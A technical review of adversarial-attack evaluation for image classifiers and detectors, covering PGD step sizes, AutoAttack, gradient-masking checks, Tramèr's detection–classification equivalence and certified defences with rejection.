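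Sometimes more or larger steps cannot lower the score, even when the model is vulnerable to another attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on recognising phishing sites. The model's output is constant over small regions, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An attack called ZOO, which estimates the slope by nudging one input feature at a time, therefore got almost no information about which changes would help. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 left the model's robustness index, which is its accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, at 0.920. In a separate run, Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, lowered the index to 0.362.

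### When a larger step makes the attack stronger

Larger steps help an attack when its steps add up to less than the perturbation budget. Once the attack can comfortably cross the allowed region, larger steps mainly make the search coarser. Two recent studies appear to disagree about larger steps because one started with an attack whose steps added up to less than the budget, while the other started with an attack that could already cross the region comfortably.

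In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated images with ten PGD steps. The table gives attack success, which they define as the percentage by which the attack lowers the detector's AUC.

| Budget | Steps of 0.01 | Steps of 0.03 | Steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (0.031) | 64.8% | 57.6% | 40.1% |
| 16/255 (0.063) | 69.8% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| 32/255 (0.125) | – | 86.8% | 87.5% |

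At the smallest budget, ten steps of 0.01 can cover about three times the budget. A step of 0.03 is nearly as large as the budget, and a step of 0.05 is larger. At 32/255, however, a step of 0.05 is only 40% of the budget, and it works slightly better than 0.03. In every row, the best step is about 30% to 50% of the budget.

These were transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on six detectors and tests it on a seventh. A step size that suits a transfer attack may not suit a direct one. Tripling the number of steps changed attack success at the chosen settings by at most 4.6 percentage points. Direct access to the detector mattered far more. At 16/255, the most resistant detector lost 54.7% of its AUC to the transfer attack and all of it to a direct attack.

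*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports the opposite result in its network-traffic experiment, where ten-step PGD grew stronger with larger steps. A lower robustness index means a stronger attack. The study used nine budgets above zero, evenly spaced up to 0.30. The second and third columns are calculated from the step size, assuming PGD starts at the original input.

| Step size | Furthest that ten steps can go | Budgets the attack can fully use | Robustness index |
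|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| 0.010 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| 0.020 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| 0.050 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| 0.100 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

The single-step attack FGSM, which always uses the full budget, gave an index of 0.713. The paper attributes PGD's weakness at small step sizes to clipping. According to the paper, ten steps of 0.01 would overshoot the box at a budget of 0.033, and clipping keeps PGD from reaching the edge. At a budget of 0.30, the ten steps supposedly add up to the whole budget.

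Neither claim follows. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget, and clipping moves any value that overshoots the budget back to its edge. PGD with these steps can therefore use all of a small budget but not all of a large one, which is the reverse of the paper's account.

Steps that are too short to reach the edge of the larger budgets explain the figures better. PGD is weaker than FGSM at every step size that cannot reach the edge of all nine budgets, and stronger at the two that can. Doubling the step from 0.05 to 0.10 brings no more budgets within reach, and the index hardly changes. The same arithmetic applies to images, although the paper calls the effect specific to normalised tabular data. The paper's recommended step, the budget divided by the number of steps, is only just large enough, because a value then reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign.

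### The best step size varies between models

Croce and Hein compared three step sizes, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, on 43 classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. Every attack had 100 steps and five random restarts. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, named by developer, under plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The last column is for AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's stronger combination of attacks. The budget ε was 4/255 for the classifier of Song and colleagues and about 8/255 for the others.

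| Developers | Unperturbed | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 84.81% | 57.42% | 57.40% | 57.60% | 56.51% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 36.64% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |
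| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% | 0.00% |

For the classifiers of Song and Mądry, the step size hardly matters and the PGD figures are nearly right. For those of Zhang and Wang and of Mustafa, the largest step, 2ε, works much better than the others, although it was a poor choice for most models. Croce and Hein suggest that a step this large turns PGD into a kind of informed random search, which helps when the loss surface leads smaller steps in the wrong direction.

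The last two classifiers have the most stable scores, and those scores are also the most misleading. Changing the step size twentyfold moves each score by less than 0.1 percentage points, but one score is at least 38 points too high and the other at least 85. The classifier of Atzmon and colleagues is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all its class scores by the same constant does not change its prediction on any input, but it made PGD much more effective.

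Averaged over all the classifiers, the best fixed setting was a step of ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. It gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a loss based on the difference between class scores. Replacing the fixed step with an automatic one lowered the cross-entropy figure only to 54.00%, so on average, changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size did.

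### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

The automatic version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε to explore the allowed region and shrinks them when progress stalls. With P for projection, g for the gradient and η for the current step size, its L∞ update is

$$u=P\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big),\qquad x^{t+1}=P\big(x^t+0.75\,(u-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big).$$

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and η did not change at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. At a budget of 8/255, η starts at 16/255 and, if every check halves it, falls to 0.125/255 after step 93. The user chooses only the total number of steps, and the schedule scales with it.

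Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained classifiers, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the value that Auto-PGD reached. A level loss curve therefore doesn't prove that an attack has found the maximum loss, even on models with useful gradients.

AutoAttack adds variety to the attacks, and counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. One is Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Another runs Auto-PGD towards each of nine wrong classes, using a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio,

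$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{s_y-\max_{i\ne y}s_i}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

where s_y is the score of the correct class and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 1, the ratio is −6/9, or −0.67. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.67, while the cross-entropy gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

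### Two cases in which better settings exposed false robustness

A longer or better-tuned attack can still be a useful test. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a classifier to give similar class scores, or logits, to a clean image and its adversarial version. Their training objective was

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(\theta,x),f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big)\Big],$$

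where f gives the logits, δ* is the perturbation from the inner maximisation, D measures distance and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. They claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong class with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released adversarial logit pairing model. The evaluation code used 20 PGD steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, left 0.6% of images correctly classified and made the model predict the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time.

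PGD needed more steps against the network trained with logit pairing than against an undefended one, but both ended with roughly 0% accuracy. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. Training had made PGD slower to find adversarial perturbations but had not removed them.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from different networks, so we don't know how much of the fall the extra steps caused.

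Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models and varied the attack settings for each. They also studied two methods from the original paper that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which makes the scores of pairs of clean images similar, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

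| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.196 | 200 steps of 0.196, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, no adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Longer runs with larger steps removed about half the apparent robustness of the two methods that need less computation, and the restarts removed nearly all the rest. The adversarially trained model lost only 7.2 points in total. On CIFAR-10, better attack settings reversed the ranking. At a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing had 27.0% accuracy against a ten-step attack, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, logit squeezing fell to 1.7% and adversarial training to 6.7%.

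A simple probability calculation shows why Mosbach and colleagues needed so many restarts. Suppose PGD breaks an image from a fraction q of the possible starting points. The chance that at least one of r independent starts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^r.$$

If q, the chance that a single restart succeeds, is one in a thousand, at least one of ten restarts will succeed about 1% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 will succeed almost always. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses from 10,000 starts for individual images, and for some images only rare starts reached a loss of 2.30. At that loss, the correct class has a probability of 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must be at least as likely.

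### What each check can rule out

Developers and reviewers use several checks for gradient masking, and each is blind to some failures.

**Convergence.** If the loss is still rising when the attack stops, the attack needs more steps. A loss that has leveled off rules out only this problem, since PGD can also level off at a poor local maximum, in a cycle or on a flat region. Checking the first-order stationary condition can reveal a cycle but not a poor local maximum.

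*Geometry Is Not Robustness* warns against judging robustness from loss curves, though its main comparison doesn't prove the point. The study trained two classifiers of clothing images, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, and attacked both with 20-step PGD. In attacks at a budget of 0.1, their average losses rose along similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. The paper contrasts these curves with robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, which came from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The experiment does show that a flat loss curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at twice that budget.

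**Random restarts** help when PGD's success depends on where it starts. If PGD could break many of the surviving images from 10% of starting points, ten restarts would break about 65% of those images and clearly lower the score. An unchanged score after ten restarts makes this unlikely, but PGD might still succeed from a much smaller share of starting points. Restarts also don't help if the objective is bad or the gradient is zero everywhere.

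A step-size sweep can reveal that the original step was too small to use the full perturbation budget or too large to find a peak. It is most informative when the attack takes enough steps to cross the allowed region even at the smallest step size. However, results can stay stable across a wide range of step sizes despite severe gradient masking, as they do for Atzmon and Pang's classifiers.

An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace a picture of a dog with any picture of a cat. Robust accuracy should therefore fall to zero as the limit grows, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Passing this check rules out complete failure of the attack, but an attack that always finds large adversarial perturbations may still miss small ones.

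If an attack that uses no gradients beats PGD, the gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein found a clear case in a CIFAR-10 classifier by Xiao and colleagues, whose output is discontinuous. Its robust accuracy was 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack left 8.0% robust accuracy on a sample of 500 images.

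When the gradient-free attack does worse, the result is much harder to interpret. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues had 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack alone, nine points higher than under AutoAttack. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values at randomly chosen nearby points. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, but its true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%. They ran SPSA from only one starting point, and it can get stuck on the same bumps in the loss surface as PGD.

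**Failure indicators.** Pintor and colleagues proposed a set of six measurements in 2022, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, to show why an attack has failed:

- The model provides no usable gradients.
- Its predictions vary randomly for the same input.
- The attack passes through a successful perturbation but returns a later, unsuccessful one.
- The optimisation stops before it has converged.
- The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real defence.
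- The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation.

Each indicator has a suggested fix, such as returning the best point instead of the last one. The fifth might have revealed the mismatch that Tramèr and colleagues found in the original attack on the integrated system. But passing all six rules out only the failures that the indicators measure, and an attack that converges smoothly to a poor local peak could still pass.

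*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) describes a test of the attack itself. The test replaces a network's last layer with a new two-class layer, trained to separate points close to the original image from selected points at the edge of the allowed region. Because the selected points are within that region, every image in the modified network has at least one adversarial example. An attack that cannot find any is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

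The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed. The test has to be set at the right difficulty, so it includes a measurement of how often random guessing finds a planted example. An attack needs to pass, but passing doesn't prove that it is strong enough. It may find the planted examples and still miss harder ones in the original network. Replacing the last layer for the test may also remove a problem, such as badly scaled scores, that hindered the attack on the original network.

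### Which checks the asymmetrically trained detectors have passed

Yin and colleagues mainly checked single detectors, while Tramèr and colleagues used their improved objective to check the complete CIFAR-10 systems. No results from gradient-free attacks, failure indicators or planted examples appear to have been published for either.

| Check | Single detectors | Complete systems |
|---|---|---|
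| More steps | Passed with up to 500 on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on MNIST | Passed with 200 steps and 10 restarts |
| Random restarts | Passed with 10 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST | Passed with 10, in the same test |
| Step-size sweep | Partly passed: three step sizes on CIFAR-10, with different numbers of steps | No published results |
| Unlimited budget | Partly passed: PGD turned noise into recognisable images | Not passed by the attack on one MNIST system |
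| Gradient-free attack | No published results | No published results |
| Failure indicators | No published results | No published results |
| Planted examples | No published results | No published results |

On MNIST, an attack with an unlimited budget failed on 5.45% of images against the system trained at 0.5, although replacing each image with an accepted picture of another digit would have succeeded. The attack's penalty on large changes may have limited it, but the result still shows that the attack did not always find a successful change when one existed.

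The single CIFAR-10 detectors seem unlikely to have the severe gradient masking found in the classifiers of Atzmon and Pang. PGD hardly affected those classifiers, but it lowers the airplane detector's AUC to about 0.92, and one detector with the same budget had an AUC of 0.99 on clean images. The detectors' gradients therefore seem useful to the attack.

Milder masking is harder to rule out. Ordinary PGD also had some success against logit squeezing, lowering accuracy from 98.8% to 70.6%, but better settings lowered it to 5.0%. The detectors' scores, by contrast, barely changed when the attack had five to twelve times as many steps. On this test, they behave like adversarially trained classifiers. Still, the published attacks used at most 50 restarts, and Mosbach and colleagues found that 10,000 restarts lowered even an adversarially trained MNIST classifier's accuracy by 4.7 points.

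AutoAttack cannot be used here without changes. It searches for wrong predictions but is not designed to avoid rejection, and its logit ratio needs at least three class scores, while a single detector outputs one. But Auto-PGD and Square Attack can maximise that score directly. Running them on all ten CIFAR-10 detectors, and keeping the higher score for each image, would test the choice of step size and the reliability of the gradients together. For the integrated system, the same two attacks could use the targeted objective of Tramèr and colleagues, once for each wrong class.

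## Whether a robust detector is easier to build than a robust classifier

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) point out in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* that robust detection has not proved easier than robust classification in practice, because adaptive attacks have broken most detection methods. They do agree that rejecting an altered input looks easier than classifying it correctly.

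*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a robust detector is easier to build. It proves that anyone with a system robust at distance ε with rejection can build from it a classifier robust at ε/2 without rejection.

### What counts as an error

Tramèr uses "detector" to mean a complete system that either labels an input or rejects it, as the integrated and generative systems do. "Rejecting system" is a clearer name here because Yin and colleagues' detectors are only parts of such systems.

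The risk R(f) is the share of clean inputs that f fails to label correctly, and rejecting a clean input counts as a failure. For a classifier without rejection, the robust risk at ε is the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified point within ε. For a rejecting system, with ⊥ for rejection, it becomes

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

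The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every perturbation within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

### Turning a rejecting system into a classifier

Suppose a rejecting system has risk α and robust risk β at distance ε. The new classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the rejecting system on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
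2. If it rejects x̂, search every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess a class at random.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the rejecting system is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Nor can the search return a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, any point x′ that it examines satisfies

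$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon,$$

and within ε of x the system gives every accepted point the correct label. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the rejecting system was robust at ε, so its robust risk is at most β. Its clean risk is at most α, since it copies every label the system gives to a clean image, and the images the system rejects already counted as errors.

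For example, suppose images lie on a line, with a picture of a dog at 0 and ε = 8. The system answers "dog" up to 1, rejects everything from there up to 8, and answers "cat" at 9. If an attacker moves the picture to 4, the search, which extends 4 in each direction, covers 0 to 8 and finds only "dog". At 5, it covers 1 to 9 and could return "cat", so the guarantee holds only up to 4, half the original distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

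The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. If an attacker moves a dog picture by up to ε to a point labelled "cat", the detector rejects it because the point halfway back to the original is still labelled "dog". Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L∞ and L2 norms but not under some other measures.

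The reverse construction lowers clean accuracy because it rejects clean images that lie close to a decision boundary. Its guaranteed clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy. Wong and Kolter (2017) had already described a fast approximation in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. They try to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's prediction, and flag the input if the proof fails. This catches every adversarial example but also flags some harmless inputs.

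### Why a classifier nobody can run still matters

The search in step 2 is infeasible for real images. With a budget of 8/255, it covers four brightness levels on either side of each of 3,072 values, or 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A neural network's output has no simple structure that would let a program skip most of these images. PGD could search for an accepted point with little computation, and on an image where the system is robust, any point it found would have the right label. But if it found none, the classifier's label would be a guess, and an attacker could look for inputs that make the search fail.

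The construction does preserve sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, because it uses the trained system unchanged and adds computation only when an input arrives. This matters because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Tramèr cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in an artificial task with Gaussian data, greater robustness requires more examples however much computation is available. He also notes that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors are on new images.

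If extra computation doesn't improve robustness, a very slow classifier with record robustness should surprise us almost as much as a fast one. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether this premise is true, so his theorem can't refute a claim that a detector is robust, but it does show how much the detector's developers are claiming.

### The review of 14 published detectors

Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detection defences into robust accuracies and compared each with the best classifier he knew of at half the budget. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added them up:

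$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{clean rejection rate}+\text{share of attacks accepted}+\text{clean error}).$$

This can count the same image twice, so the developers' actual claims may be stronger than the figures he derived.

Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system illustrates the check. It had 95% clean accuracy, and at a threshold that rejected 20% of clean images, it missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. Its claimed robust accuracy is therefore at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. By the theorem, an inefficient classifier would have 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, at which the best existing classifier had 10%. On MNIST, the same developers reported results at an L2 budget of 8.9. That exceeds the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit, so an attacker could usually replace an image with one of a different digit.

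The table gives all the CIFAR-10 claims, by developer.

| Developers | Budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
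| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

Across the three datasets, 12 of the 14 defences implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of the 12, but for three the margin was seven points or less. His main explanation is that most developers tested against fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

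Passing the check is no evidence that a claim is true. Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. Its implied robust accuracy of 66% was below the classifiers' 79%, so the claim passes the check. But Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the detector in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used PGD to make the image's class scores match those of a clean image from another class, averaging over the random noise. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

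### Applying the check to the asymmetrically trained detectors

This check does not work for the tests of single detectors under longer PGD runs, because their results are AUCs, and Tramèr notes that an AUC alone gives no useful bound on robust risk.

His table does include Yin and colleagues, with at least 90% at an L2 budget of 1.7, but he does not say which experiment this comes from. That figure is hard to reconcile with their attack on the complete system, which needed an average L2 change of 1.5 when the system accepted 95% of clean images. If 90% of images were safe up to 1.7, the average would be at least 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, even if the other images needed no change. The figures could agree only through rounding, or if the 90% describes a different threshold or system. The budget may have been converted from the L∞ norm, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about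 1.7. That conversion would be invalid because the L2 ball contains many perturbations that the L∞ box excludes.

The robust accuracies of the complete systems at 8/255 make a cleaner test. They differ from Tramèr's definition only in that a clean image the system rejects can still count as safe. Both systems rejected 5% of clean images, so each figure is at most five points too high. Under that definition, the integrated system's re-measured 11% would be between 6% and 11%, and the generative system's 37% would be between 32% and 37%.

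At half the budget, 4/255, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy. The re-measured figures and the original attacks' overestimates of 30% and 55% are all well below that. The check would not have exposed the overestimates, because it can only flag claims that beat the best classifiers.

Classifiers have improved since. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which lists results from the RobustBench leaderboard, reports 71.1% for a 2023 classifier by Peng and colleagues and 70.7% for one by Wang and colleagues. Both were tested with AutoAttack at the full 8/255, with no option to reject. Their scores are nearly twice the generative system's 37%, though the comparison is uneven because the classifiers are several years newer. By the reverse construction, Peng's classifier also implies an inefficient rejecting system with 71.1% at 16/255. The asymmetrically trained detectors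 are therefore not close to any limit that the theorem sets, so the theorem doesn't explain their low scores.

### Provable results with a detection option

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks, because their robust accuracy is proven for every perturbation within the budget. Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that either classify an input or flag it as adversarial, and obtained guarantees for the combination. The last column of the table gives the certified accuracy of a classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues, as Tramèr reports it.

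| Budget for the rejecting system | Clean accuracy with rejection | Certified accuracy with rejection, at least | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 36.4% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 33.6% | 32.1% | 33% |

The certified figures nearly match across each row, as they would if the only effect of rejection were to double the distance a system could cover. Tramèr takes this as support for his thesis but warns that the theorem is less informative here, because with unlimited computation one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the perturbation budget. An inefficient classifier with better certified accuracy would therefore not be surprising.

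In the table, certified accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is 36.4% with rejection and 33% without, a gain of about three points, though the task is easier with rejection. At 16/255, the rejecting system classifies only a third of clean images correctly, but it certifies nearly all of those.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) extends this approach by giving the network several classes for rejected inputs. It claims a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods. Some trade-off seems unavoidable, since *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that one exists between ordinary performance and robustness no matter which algorithm chooses the region in which to abstain.

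Tramèr reaches a similar conclusion by carrying over an earlier result for classifiers. On certain tasks, any classifier with low clean error must have high robust risk at some distance ε, and the theorem extends this to rejecting systems. (His paper gives their distance as ε/2, but the theorem yields 2ε.)

### What the equivalence leaves open

A factor of two in distance can matter a lot. The classifier used for the L∞ comparisons on CIFAR-10 had 59% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. A system that can reject inputs could therefore reach 59% at 20/255 without implying a breakthrough, while the classifier alone would have at most 44% there. The theorem does not rule out this advantage, which is real when rejecting inputs is acceptable.

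Speed could also make a detector valuable, even if it only matched the robustness of classifiers at half its perturbation budget. The constructions show that if a robust classifier exists, so does a robust rejecting system, and vice versa, but converting either into the other requires a computationally infeasible search. Tramèr considers an efficient version of his reduction implausible, at least with this method of searching for an accepted point.

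The result also depends on not penalizing rejections under attack. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) objects that this lets a system reject even infinitesimal perturbations, and proposes penalizing rejections according to the size of the perturbation. In one version, the penalty falls steadily as the perturbation grows.

A stricter rule of this kind would bring detection closer to classification. Suppose a system must label every perturbation up to distance r correctly and may reject only between r and ε. A small extension of Tramèr's argument, with a search radius of (ε − r)/2, gives a classifier that is robust at (ε + r)/2. With ε = 8 and r = 2, an image moved by 5 is only 3 from a point that the system must accept, and every point within 3 of it is at most 8 from the original, so any label the system accepts there is correct. The classifier is robust at 5 instead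 of ε/2 = 4, and the advantage of rejection disappears as r approaches ε.

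## Whether the result holds for other detectors

Yin and colleagues compared a trained detector's score under the training attack with the same detector's score under longer attacks. Later papers on other detectors seldom repeat that comparison. They usually report the AUC on clean inputs and under one attack, which shows how much that attack lowers the AUC but not whether a longer one would lower it further.

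Most of these detectors look for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs or outliers. A photograph of a house number is an outlier for a model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The attacker alters the outlier until the detector accepts it, much as they would alter a dog picture to get it past a cat detector.

### From a detector to an image generator

In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) trained one detector per dataset to separate real images from perturbed outliers, then used it to generate new images by running PGD on outliers until the detector's score was high. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small images for the CIFAR-10 detector, and from ImageNet for the three detectors trained on larger images of faces, cats and churches.

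The biggest change was dropping the perturbation budget. Each PGD step moves the image a fixed L2 distance along the gradient without projecting it back. The number of steps starts at zero and grows during training, up to 25 steps of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 2.0 for faces. Yin and colleagues also ran five PGD steps on the real images, which the original asymmetrical method leaves clean.

Removing the budget makes the ideal detector easy to work out. Let D(x) be the detector's output and α its highest value anywhere. An unlimited attacker moves every outlier to a point where D equals α, so the quantity that training tries to raise satisfies

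$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\log(1-\alpha)\;\le\;\log\alpha+\log(1-\alpha)\;\le\;-\log 4.$$

Both inequalities become equalities only when D is 1/2 on all real data and at most 1/2 everywhere else. The ideal detector therefore learns at best which images can occur, not how common they are. This is weaker than the claim in the 2019 abstract that the objective supports learning the distribution of each class.

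Even the modest claim doesn't guarantee detection, because a detector that outputs 1/2 for every input also reaches −log 4. The result rules out outliers that score higher than real images, but outliers can still score the same. Trained detectors presumably do better because PGD takes a limited number of steps, so most outliers don't reach the real data.

A detector's robustness also depends on where the training attacks start. In a two-dimensional simulation, Yin and colleagues trained one detector with outliers spread evenly over the plane and another with outliers bunched in one corner. The first ended with no high-scoring regions away from the real data, but the second kept some because no PGD run from the corner reached them, so training never lowered the scores there. An attacker who starts somewhere new could find such regions with no more steps than the training attack used.

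Training on faces failed at first. The detector reached 100% accuracy within a few hundred iterations, but the perturbed outliers showed no facial features. They had moved only a small fraction of the available distance from where they began, even though the attack put no limit on the size of the perturbation. The steps were all the same length, so most of them probably cancelled out. Yin and colleagues believe the detector had learned a few low-level features that were enough to separate faces from outliers but gave PGD no useful direction. They fixed this by penalising large gradients of the detector's score.

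The airplane detector that failed in 2019 had also reached a perfect score against its training attack almost immediately. The new failure makes it more plausible that a shortcut caused the old one. But in the new case, the real and perturbed images came from different datasets, so the shortcut could have involved differences unrelated to PGD noise. The fix also didn't involve the step size.

### How the later detectors did under attack

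For the CIFAR-10 detection test, Yin and colleagues limited the perturbations again. They trained a separate detector with an L2 budget of 0.25 for real images and 0.5 for outliers, using ten steps of 0.1 for both. They then attacked the outliers with AutoAttack, presumably using only the parts that work on a single score. The table compares the detector with RATIO, a classifier by Augustin, Meinke and Hein. RATIO is trained on perturbed real images and perturbed outliers, and learns to give the perturbed outliers equal probabilities for all classes.

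| Outliers | 2022 detector, clean | 2022 detector, attacked | RATIO, clean | RATIO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.965 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.883 | 0.703 | 0.916 | 0.730 |
| ImageNet | 0.897 | 0.712 | 0.913 | 0.735 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On CIFAR-100 outliers, AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained detector's AUC from about 0.88 to 0.70. That is a large drop, but the AUC of a classifier trained on unperturbed outliers fell from 0.914 to 0.027 on the same test, so adversarial training clearly helped. We can't tell how much of the detector's drop comes from AutoAttack being stronger than the ten-step attack used in training, because we don't have its AUC under that weaker attack.

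The detectors for larger images, trained without a budget, were tested against Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five random restarts. At an L2 radius of 7, the face detector's AUC stayed at or above 0.993 for every set of outliers, and the cat detector's lowest AUC was 0.981. The church detector was weaker. Its worst result was on CIFAR-10 images, where its AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.871.

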